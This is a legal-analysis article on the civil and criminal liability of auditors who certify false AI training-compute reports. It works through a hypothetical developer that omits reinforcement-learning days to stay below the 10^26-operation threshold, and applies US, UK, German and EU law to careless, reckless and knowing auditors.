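# Civil and criminal liability of auditors who certify false AI compute reports

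## Compute reports, their auditors and an example of a false certificate

Auditor liability is the body of law that determines when a professional who signs a false statement about a client must pay for the resulting harm or can be prosecuted for it. Most of it developed around company accounts. It may soon matter for artificial intelligence, because several US states now regulate AI developers according to how much computation went into a model, and only the developer has direct knowledge of that amount. Rather than rely on the developer's word, a government could ask a private auditor to check and certify the figure. If the figure turned out to be false, courts would have to decide who could sue or prosecute the auditor and how much the auditor owed. Legislators would have to decide whether to cap that amount, and whether large payouts make auditors more careful or just drive the good ones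 out of the work.

No known statute requires a private auditor to certify a compute figure. An auditor's liability for a false certificate therefore has to be worked out by analogy with that of company auditors and product certifiers, and the analogies are not always close.

### Training compute and legal thresholds

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Nobody counts the operations one at a time. A developer works the total out from the machines:

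operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

"Chips" is the number of processors on the job, and the peak rate is the fastest speed the manufacturer quotes for each one. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach, since they spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. An outsider can check the chip count and the running time fairly easily, because both leave invoices, logs and electricity bills. The peak rate is on a data sheet, but it depends on the number format (chips work faster on shorter numbers), so the outsider also has to establish which format the developer used. Utilisation is the hardest input to check, because it usually comes from the developer's own measurements.

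Laws use this total to decide which developers to regulate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That number is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York use the same number, though New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also adopt it.

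Legislators worry about dangerous capability and use compute as a stand-in for it. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists and easy to argue about afterwards, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to set the compute threshold so that it covers only the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Oddly, the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

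Both the Illinois Act and the federal bill count the compute used for the original training run, any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and any reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earns a good score.

### What the developer reports and what the auditor signs

A *compute report* is a developer's statement of how much compute it used to train a model. No law prescribes its contents, but most of them follow from the formula: the model, the number and type of chips, the number format and peak rate, the measured utilisation, the start and end of each phase of training, and the total. A useful report would also list what the developer left out and why, since leaving something out is the easiest way to lower the total.

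A *compute certificate* is an outside auditor's signed opinion that a compute report is correct. Existing audit provisions suggest what form it might take. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors of the largest developers would have to describe the period they covered, the materials and methods they used, and any limits on their access. A lead partner would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methodology and the nature of the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign. A compute certificate modeled on these provisions would identify the compute report, the legal definition of training compute, and the records the auditor relied on, such as job logs, chip invoices and power bills.

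It would also state a level of *assurance*, meaning how much confidence the opinion is meant to give. Financial auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high, from limited assurance, which is lower and rests mostly on inquiries and plausibility checks. An auditor who offers only limited assurance promises less, so a claimant will find it harder to show that the auditor broke the promise.

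### A developer that leaves out 28 days

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation, for 75 days. The chips together perform 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Seventy-five days is 6.48 million seconds, so the total is 1.30 × 10^26 operations. The run passes the 10^26 threshold on its 58th day.

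The developer spends the first 47 days teaching the model to predict text and the other 28 on reinforcement learning. Its compute report covers only those first 47 days, or 4.06 million seconds, and gives a total of 8.1 × 10^25 operations, which is 19% below the threshold. The omitted 28 days used another 4.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the true total.

Every input in this report is accurate for the days it covers, but the report is false because it omits four weeks of reinforcement learning. The developer could have reached a similar result by reporting all 75 days and stating utilisation as 30% instead of 40%, which gives 9.7 × 10^25. An auditor who accepted a slightly low utilisation figure might have a decent defence, because honest engineers can differ by a few points. Ignoring the reinforcement learning would be harder to defend, because the auditor would have to explain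 away the wording of the statute.

The one argument available to a developer is that producing the model's trial answers is not training. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing those answers, and only part of it into adjusting the model. This matters because about 39% of the 28 days' operations must count before the total passes 10^26. However, the Illinois Act and the federal bill both refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which more naturally covers the whole process, and the example reads the words that way.

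Suppose also that the developer has never trained another model near the threshold, and that its revenue and spending are high enough to meet the other tests in these laws. Whether the laws apply to the developer then depends only on the compute figure. An auditor signs a certificate that the figure is correct.

How much trouble the auditor is in depends on what it knew, and three versions of the auditor cover most of the possibilities:

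- The **careless** auditor checks the multiplication, matches the 50,000 chips to invoices, and stops. It never finds out what the chips did after day 47, as a competent auditor would have.
- The **reckless** auditor sees from the power bills that the same chips ran at full load for another four weeks. It suspects more training and signs without asking.
- The **knowing** auditor has read the full job log, has worked out the 1.30 × 10^26 for itself, and signs anyway.

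The certificate reads the same in all three cases.

A false certificate can affect four parties outside the developer. A lender reads it, concludes that the developer has no frontier-model duties to pay for, makes a loan on that basis, and loses money when the false report is discovered. A person is injured because of the model, such as a patient whose hospital loses its systems in a cyberattack that the model carried out. The patient has never heard of the certificate. A competitor trains a model of about the same size, reports it honestly, pays for the audits that follow, and loses customers to a rival without those costs. The regulator sees a certified figure below the threshold and turns its attention elsewhere. All four are *third parties*, meaning anyone other than the auditor and the client, and much of the law of auditor liability is about which third parties can bring a claim.

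### The audits that exist so far

As of December 2026, Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, a bill is before Congress, and six companies have made a promise to the White House.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The term covers frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes this as the only third-party audit requirement in any US AI law at that date, though Virginia has told state officials to study a similar scheme.

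The Illinois audit covers compliance with one section of the Act. The Illinois General Assembly wrote "this Section", and DLA Piper reads the duty that way, although Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. The section deals with the developer's "frontier AI framework", its written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and with related reports and statements. It requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, which must cover such things as release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments but need not cover training compute.

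Illinois also imposes its penalties on developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The engrossed, pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets only the Attorney General collect them and creates no private right to sue. It also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, which helps victims of a bad audit because the ordinary law of negligence and fraud stays in place.

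The FRONTIER Act would go further. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July 2026 and its referral to two House committees, with no later step. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The bill sorts developers into tiers:

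| Tier | Test, in addition to training a model above 10^26 operations | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | None |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | The yearly audit, plus an assessment at least every six months |

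*Independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary, would carry out the six-monthly assessments. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, while the yearly auditor would only check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The bill would prohibit IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations and give them broad immunity from lawsuits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk, including those in the Illinois law. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, the only existing audit duty might disappear before the first audit took place.

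The White House accord has no statutory basis. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI; reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcement. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it in many respects as a voluntary path towards self-regulation.

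The deadlines were announced on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the companies' agreement to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines. The companies must form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the January date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Rules for the auditors are also missing. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor published by Federal News Network, calls for such rules, partly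 so that firms that skimp on the work cannot undercut firms that do it properly.

### The figure that comes before the audit

All of these audits concern how a developer manages danger. None of the dated commitments under the accord mentions training compute, and neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act's audit and registration provisions require a developer to report its compute figure or an auditor to check it. Yet under both laws, whether a developer is covered depends first on that figure. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is a frontier developer with enough money. If the regulator believes that the figure is 8.1 × 10^25, it has no reason to expect a framework, a registration or an audit.

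The developer's duties depend on the true compute figure, so the false certificate does not remove them. It hides the breach, and the penalties can grow while the breach stays hidden. The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, so a developer that went a year without publishing a required framework could owe up to $365 million for that failure alone. A lender who trusted the certificate would not have accounted for this liability when pricing the loan.

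An auditor could discover the problem by chance at a developer that is already subject to the rules. The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, so an auditor who checks this properly needs to know which models those are, and that could lead to questions about compute. The developer in the example has no such auditor. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements by developers would not clearly apply to its compute report either, because the ban covers only the subjects that a transparency report must address, and compute is not one of them. The compute certificate may be the only outside check that this developer ever faces, so the auditor's potential liability under ordinary civil and criminal law matters a good deal.

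### Civil and criminal liability

In a civil case, someone who has suffered a loss, or sometimes a public body, sues the auditor for money or for an order to do or stop something. The claimant usually has to show only that its version is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It can seek a fine or, for individuals such as those who sign for an audit firm, a prison sentence.

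Civil penalties fall between the two. They look like fines, but the government can collect them without a criminal conviction, and the money does not ordinarily go to the people who were harmed. The FRONTIER Act would use both civil penalties and criminal sanctions to enforce emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a dangerous model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the civil penalty for breaking such an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

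One false certificate can lead to civil and criminal cases at the same time. A jury might acquit the auditor of fraud because it had a reasonable doubt about what the auditor knew, but the lender could still win a lawsuit on the same evidence because it has less to prove.

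## Degrees of fault, from carelessness to crime

Before the auditor's state of mind matters, a lender or a prosecutor has to show that the certificate is false and that the falsehood is *material*, meaning important enough to affect someone's decision.

A compute certificate is an opinion, which makes it harder to show that it is false. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker does not really hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it omits something about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to know. The knowing auditor does not believe its own certificate, and the reckless auditor omits power bills that cast doubt on it. The careless auditor is harder to classify because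 it believes what it signs. Its certificate would be false in this sense if it listed job logs the auditor had not reviewed, or implied a check that never took place. This is a good reason to require auditors to list the records they reviewed, since a court can test a list more easily than a bare opinion.

The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is material. In securities cases, US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably have thought the fact important. In prosecutions for false statements to the federal government, they ask whether the statement could have influenced an official decision. Under the compute laws, that decision depends on whether the model is above or below 10^26 operations. A 1% error is material if it moves a model across that line, while reporting 6 × 10^26 operations instead of 9 × 10^26 might not change any of the developer's legal duties. Leaving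 out the 28 days moves the model across the line, so the omission is material under either test.

### Carelessness, recklessness and knowledge

*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a competent auditor would take. The test is objective, so the careless auditor's good faith is no defense. The auditor accepted the developer's figure for the running time without checking it, although the check would have been easy and that figure hid the omission.

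*Gross negligence* is an extreme departure from the same standard, and courts disagree about how extreme. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court described it as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing". German courts ask whether someone failed to do what would have been obvious to anyone. The difference can be expensive, because contracts and statutes that limit an auditor's liability often don't cover gross negligence. The careless auditor was probably grossly negligent under the German test, since the legal definition of compute mentions reinforcement learning by name and the auditor never asked whether there had been any. It might not meet New York's test, because nothing suggests that it was indifferent to the truth.

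*Recklessness* means signing while aware of a serious risk that the statement is false, or without caring whether it is true. Since *R v G* (2003), English criminal law has required that the defendant actually saw the risk and that taking it was unreasonable. US courts in securities cases also accept a danger so obvious that the defendant must have seen it, so a jury can disbelieve an auditor who denies that the power bills alerted it to the danger. Recklessness can also amount to civil fraud. The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a person commits fraud by making a false statement without caring whether it is true, and New York's highest court took a similar view of auditors in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931).

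*Knowledge* means being aware that the statement is false. US courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the Supreme Court borrowed the rule from criminal law, the defendant must believe that a fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The reckless auditor in the example suspects that there was more training but may not consider it very likely, and failing to ask may not be a deliberate step. If the auditor had emailed the developer not to send the job log, a prosecutor would have a much better case, and the result could be a prison sentence rather than only a civil claim.

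Audit firms also divide the work, so a junior may see the power bills and never mention them to the partner who signs. The partner would then lack the knowledge that most of the relevant crimes require, however badly the firm supervised its staff. Someone who lost money could still sue the firm for negligence.

### Evidence that would separate the three auditors

The careless auditor matched the chips to their invoices. This was close to useless for finding the missing days, because the developer owned the same chips whether it trained for 47 days or 75.

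Power records are better. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, so the whole cluster draws 75 megawatts. The 47 reported days account for about 85 gigawatt-hours. The bills for all 75 days come to about 135 gigawatt-hours, which leaves 50 gigawatt-hours unexplained. This gap does not prove that the developer trained the model for longer, because chips also use electricity when they run a finished model for customers or train a different one.

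An auditor who saw the power bills could have settled the matter just by asking for the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. The log records who started each task, on which machines and for how long it ran. In the example, it would show a reinforcement-learning job that began on day 48 by loading the model saved on day 47.

A claimant then has to prove what the auditor saw, and the best evidence is in the auditor's own files. If the working papers contain neither the bills nor a request for the log, the auditor looks careless. The auditor looks reckless if access records for the developer's shared online folder show that someone at the audit firm opened the power bills two days before the firm signed, yet the working papers contain no follow-up question. A spreadsheet with a total of 1.30 × 10^26 would be enough to show knowledge, at least by whoever made it.

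A request missing from an auditor's files may mean that nobody thought of it, or that somebody decided it was safer not to ask. The rules for AI audits could make this ambiguity worse. Both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act let a developer protect its secrets by restricting an auditor's note-taking and copying. If compute audits ran on the same terms, an auditor might have almost nothing in its files, and a lender would struggle to prove what the auditor had seen. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers and their IVOs keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. For the yearly audit, the developer would only have to keep the report.

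### What a competent compute auditor would do

Courts judge negligence by comparing an auditor's work with that of a competent auditor, and there is no profession of compute auditors to use for the comparison. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but nobody has written equivalent rules for compute.

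A court can find an auditor negligent even if there is no established standard for compute audits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sending out tugs without working radios, although few owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. A compute auditor could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals also failed to check the logs. The parties would call expert witnesses, who would derive a standard from the closest existing materials.

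The most useful of these is probably ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. It requires suitable criteria, enough competence in the subject, and professional scepticism. Management's written statements do not replace other evidence. The standard allows both reasonable and limited assurance, but even in a limited engagement, an auditor who finds signs of a material misstatement must do further work until it can resolve the doubt. Under that rule, the reckless auditor is at fault at either level of assurance. The careless auditor might not be at fault if it promised only limited assurance and said clearly that it had not tested the running time. A related standard, ISAE 3410, covers greenhouse gas statements. These are a close parallel because companies often calculate emissions by multiplying the fuel they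 burned by a conversion factor.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models let a developer choose its own method of estimating training compute, so long as it judges the result accurate to within 30%. The compute report in the example falls well outside that margin, because the true total is about 60% above the reported one. If the developer had instead reported all 75 days and put utilisation at 30.8% rather than 40%, the total would have been 9.98 × 10^25, just below the US threshold, and the true figure would have been slightly less than 30% higher. A developer who chose the low number on purpose could not claim to have used its best judgment, but an auditor who accepted it in good faith could point to an official tolerance. Thirty per cent is generous for a figure used only to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. A sensible court would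 expect more checking the closer a reported total came to the threshold.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor trusts the developer. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level, and at the highest can rule out materially significant deception. The paper recommends the first level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

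These levels concern the safety and security of a whole company, so they do not apply neatly to a single number, but they do help distinguish errors an auditor should catch from those it could reasonably miss. An auditor could find the missing 28 days with only a power bill and a log. If the developer had run the reinforcement learning on chips rented abroad through another company, the auditor would have needed something close to the fourth level to find it. No court should find an auditor negligent for missing that unless the auditor had some warning.

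The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), which concerned a certifier whose client had put industrial silicone into breast implants. The claimant argued that checking the client's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. According to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026), the Court held that the certifier had no general duty to examine business records but had to act once it had evidence that the product might not comply. An auditor would cite the first part of that holding and a claimant the second. The claimant could also point out that the implant certifier was assessing a product and its quality system, with the invoices as side evidence. A compute auditor certifies a number that comes from business records, so it can hardly say that reading them was outside its job.

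### Unsettled concepts and a countable quantity

Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubts that liability can do much to discipline AI auditors in general. She argues that financial auditors work with settled terms such as "materiality" and "going concern", while AI auditors work with "fairness" and "explainability", whose meanings researchers and lawyers still dispute. AI laws are also new and vague, and much of the work involves predicting risks. She therefore expects auditors to make more apparent errors, and lawsuits to be costly and hard to predict. Langenbucher uses this argument against strict liability, under which an auditor would pay for a false certificate without proof of fault. But it also applies to negligence claims, because a court that cannot determine the right answer will have trouble finding that a competent auditor would have reached it.

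Most of this does not apply to compute. The number of operations in a training run is a fact about the past, so the auditor does not have to predict it. Two competent engineers with the same logs should get close to the same total. Langenbucher mentions the EU's compute threshold and methods for calculating training compute, in a footnote on the rules that will shape auditors' work.

Which operations to count remains unsettled. The US laws do not address the use of an older model to write training text for a new one, and Illinois counts "other material modifications" without defining them. An auditor who accepted the developer's argument that producing trial answers is not training, and disclosed this in the certificate, would have a fair defence to a negligence claim, even if a court later preferred the broader reading.

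An auditor who thought of the argument only after facing a claim would be in a much weaker position. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about false claims for government money, the Supreme Court considered what the defendants believed at the time rather than what a reasonable person might have believed. The knowing auditor counted the reinforcement learning and got 1.30 × 10^26. If courts took the same approach to compute certificates, it could not defend itself with a narrower definition that it never used.

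Langenbucher is on stronger ground when she points out that AI auditors usually have limited access to their clients' systems, and that the public tends to read more into a certificate than the auditor tested. Both problems would affect compute audits. A hospital might take a compute certificate as evidence that a model was safe, though the certificate does not cover safety. And an auditor who sees one data centre cannot vouch for another that the developer has hidden. These are reasons to require fault before an auditor pays, and to make certificates state their limits. They do little to excuse the three auditors in the example, who could all have found the missing days by asking.

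### Crimes that a knowing auditor could commit

Several existing offences look as if they were made for a false compute certificate, but some of them cover only company accounts.

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum prison term | Could it cover a compute certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowing and willful | 5 years in most cases | Yes, in a matter within federal jurisdiction |
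| Falsifying or destroying records, 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Knowing, with intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years | Yes, in a matter within federal jurisdiction |
| Failing to keep audit papers, 18 U.S.C. 1520 | Knowing and willful | 10 years | No, only audits of companies that issue securities |
| Misleading audit report, UK Companies Act 2006, s. 507 | Knowing or reckless | None, only a fine | No, only reports on a company's annual accounts |
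| False audit reporting, German Commercial Code (HGB), s. 332 | Usually intent | 3 years, or 5 in serious cases | No, only audits of company accounts and related reports |

Section 1001 is the most natural charge. The prosecution must prove that the defendant made a material false statement, or concealed a material fact by a trick or scheme. The defendant must have acted knowingly and willfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. This standard covers an auditor who knowingly certifies a false report, but not one who is merely careless. Whether it covers a reckless auditor depends largely on the court. Some federal appeals courts have let juries convict defendants who disregarded the truth and consciously tried not to learn it. An individual faces a fine of up to $250,000, or more where the gain or loss is large.

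The statement must also concern a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. No federal agency has a duty to collect compute certificates, so a certificate that went only to a lender or to Illinois officials would normally fall outside section 1001. The wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. 1343, could cover some of these cases. It applies to schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, and carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if the scheme affects a financial institution. An auditor who knew the report was false and helped the developer obtain its loan could face this charge. An auditor who only helped the developer avoid regulation probably could not, because a regulator's chance to regulate is not property.

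Congress created sections 1519 and 1520 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had destroyed documents about its client Enron. Section 1519 applies even if no investigation has started, provided the person acts in contemplation of one. It would clearly cover an auditor who deleted its copy of the job log to keep it from a federal investigator. It might also cover the false certificate itself if the auditor wrote it to mislead a federal agency, because the text forbids falsifying "any record, document, or tangible object" to influence an agency's work. On that reading, the maximum sentence for the same lie would be 20 years instead of five. An auditor could throw away its compute papers after a month without committing an offence under section 1520.

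The British offence is the only one in the table that covers recklessness in general terms, but it applies only to the auditor's report on annual accounts. A British prosecutor would therefore have to use the Fraud Act 2006, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Act treats a representation as false if it is untrue or misleading and the maker knows that it is, or that it might be. This covers an auditor with suspicions, but the prosecution must also prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. The audit fee might count as the gain.

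Germany's section 332 punishes an auditor who reports falsely on the result of an audit, conceals important facts in the audit report, or issues a false audit opinion. German courts treat auditors who know a statement may be false and accept that possibility as acting intentionally, so the section already covers some reckless auditors. After the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, the legislature raised the maximum sentence to five years for false opinions on the accounts of listed companies and other public-interest entities. It also made issuing such an opinion through gross carelessness a crime, with up to two years in prison, so prosecutors need not prove that the auditor suspected anything. Anyone drafting an offence for compute certificates could cite this as a precedent for punishing auditors who did not know a certificate was false, but the German offence relies on detailed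 professional standards that compute auditing lacks.

### Bans written for AI auditors

Legislators in California and in Congress have so far drafted bans only on knowing misrepresentation by AI auditors. The sanctions differ considerably.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required yearly audits of the developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden an auditor to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in its report and let the state Attorney General seek civil penalties. It would also have allowed penalties for auditors who broke the other audit rules "intentionally or with reckless disregard", so an auditor who recklessly ignored the required methods might have paid a penalty without having lied.

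The penalty amounts are hard to work out. The bill set a maximum of $50,000 for a first violation of the section on computing clusters, which does not apply to auditors. It then set $100,000 for any later violation, and $10 million in total for related ones. It also singled out auditors who violated a paragraph about publishing the report, but that duty belonged to the developer. This looks like a numbering mistake, because the next paragraph contained the ban on misrepresentation. If the bill had become law, the first auditor to face a penalty could have used these problems to contest it. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

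California's second attempt became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The March 2026 version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, part of a database of AI laws, repeated the ban on knowing misrepresentation but attached no penalty. The official digest of the final version does not mention the ban. According to the digest, auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law's requirements, and any violation is a ground for removal from a new state registry and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. From 1 January 2029, nobody outside the registry may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, so removal would end that line of business. If a licensed accountant breaks the law, the state agency must tell the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate. An accounting firm could therefore risk its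 main licence over a small AI contract. The March version covered only audits that a state statute requires, which would leave out a compute certificate.

Section 5(o) of the FRONTIER Act forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation "or omission" in a report or opinion under that section. The reference to omissions would help in a case like the example, where the report misleads by leaving something out. But the section's civil penalties apply only to developers. The direct sanction for an IVO is the loss of its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke on finding that the IVO had failed to comply with its obligations. The bill does not say that the failure must be deliberate, so a careless IVO could lose its licence even though the bill bans only knowing falsehoods. An IVO that knowingly made a false report could also face prison under section 1001, because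 it sends its reports to a federal official. None of this would apply to the yearly auditor, whose work comes under a different section with no such ban, or to someone who signed a compute certificate privately.

The Illinois Act has no clause on misrepresentation by auditors, and its civil penalties apply only to developers. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they can rely on good faith only if the statement was also reasonable, which is close to a negligence standard. If a large developer and its auditor both signed the same false statement about risk, the developer could face a civil penalty for carelessness, while the auditor would owe none under the Act even if it knew the statement was false.

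## Financial loss and the duty to third parties

None of these bans would repay the lender. It would have to sue the auditor, and its chances depend heavily on how much the auditor knew. If the auditor knew the certificate was false, or was reckless about whether it was, the lender can sue for fraud. US courts generally allow a fraud claim by anyone the auditor had reason to expect would rely on the certificate. If the auditor was only careless, the lender has to sue for negligence and must first show that the auditor owed it a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person. Many claims against auditors fail at this point, however bad the audit was.

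### Why courts limit claims for lost money

The lender has suffered *pure economic loss*, meaning that it lost money without physical injury or property damage. Courts are much more cautious about these claims than about claims for physical harm, such as an injured patient's.

*Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (Lucas, 1992), the California Supreme Court's main decision on auditors, uses a car crash that blocks a bridge to illustrate the problem. The careless driver has to pay for the injuries and the wrecked cars. But thousands of other people also lose money because they cannot cross, including workers who miss shifts and shops that miss customers. These losses are all foreseeable, but probably no court would make the driver pay for them.

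A developer can email a false certificate to every bank it deals with, at no cost and without telling the auditor. Suppose an auditor charged $300,000 for a certificate it issued carelessly, and five banks that relied on it each lost $100 million on loans to the developer. If the auditor were liable for all of these losses, it would owe $500 million, more than 1,600 times its fee, and it could not have predicted that sum when it set the fee.

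Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented in *Bily*, thought that courts exaggerate this danger. She wrote that the exposure is uncertain but limited, because only people who relied on the accounts can claim, accounts go out of date within a few years, and the total depends on how much the client can borrow. The number of operations in a past training run never changes, so a compute certificate doesn't go out of date as accounts do, but lenders would probably stop relying on it once the developer trained a larger model.

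### Ultramares v. Touche

Benjamin Cardozo, then Chief Judge of New York's highest court, made the classic argument for limiting auditors' liability in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931).

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet for the end of 1923. The accountants knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors, and they supplied 32 numbered copies. Nobody told them which creditors would see it or how much those creditors might lend. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent.

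Ultramares, a finance company, had previously done only a little cash business with Stern. When Stern asked for loans in March, Ultramares insisted on a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and began to lend. In December 1924 it made three more loans totaling $165,000. Stern was bankrupt by 2 January, and Ultramares sued the accountants.

Their audit had been poor. In February, a junior accountant named Siess entered $644,758 in December sales for which customers still owed money. A Stern employee then wrote in another $706,843 of fictitious sales underneath. Siess saw the new entry, assumed it was correct and included it in the total. He thought somebody would check it later, but a jury could find that nobody did. Stern's journal had no matching entry, and the seventeen supporting invoices lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers. The accountants had other warnings.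 They had already corrected $303,863 of errors in an inventory that Stern valued at $347,219, and they had learned that Stern had pledged the same debts to several banks at once.

The accountants replied that they had tested about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that these included any of the seventeen. Cardozo thought sampling was probably good enough for ordinary entries but could not show whether the December accounts existed. The careless compute auditor made a similar mistake by relying on the chip invoices.

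A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence. Cardozo accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but threw out the award because the accountants owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. If they did, he wrote, a "thoughtless slip or blunder" could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Ultramares had relied on *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which the same court made public weighers pay for a careless certificate. A seller had asked them to weigh beans and give the buyer a copy of the result, and the buyer overpaid because the weight was wrong. Cardozo distinguished the cases by the purpose of the work. Informing the buyer was the "end and aim" of the weighing, whereas Touche had worked mainly for Stern, which could show the balance sheet to whomever it liked.

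Cardozo also worried about the effect on the rest of the law. If careless accountants were liable to nearly all the same people as dishonest ones, the courts' long effort to define fraud would have been wasted. Lawyers who gave careless opinions on bonds would have to compensate every investor who relied on them. He thought only a legislature should make so large a change. He added that an auditor can reasonably trust a client that seems honest, but might have to be suspicious of the same client if the auditor also owed a duty to investors. This last argument has little force for a compute certificate, because the reason to require one is to have somebody be suspicious of the developer.

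Ultramares did better with its fraud claim. The trial judge had dismissed it without letting the jury decide, and Cardozo ordered a new trial. The accountants had certified that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's accounts, and had separately given their opinion that it presented a true view of Stern's finances. The first statement was one of fact, and they had made it as if they knew it was true. If they had never looked at the records behind the $706,843, they had claimed knowledge they did not have, which New York law treated as fraud even if they believed what they said. A jury could also infer from very careless work that the accountants did not genuinely believe their opinion. The firm was responsible for what its juniors did.

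A compute certificate would probably mix facts and opinions in the same way. Suppose the careless auditor writes that the compute report agrees with the developer's job logs without ever having opened the logs. Under *Ultramares*, the lender could sue for fraud and avoid the question of duty. If the auditor writes only that the total is correct in its opinion, the lender would have to sue for negligence, unless the work was so thin that a jury could doubt whether the auditor believed its own opinion. Well-advised auditors will therefore certify as few facts as they can, unless legislators prescribe the wording.

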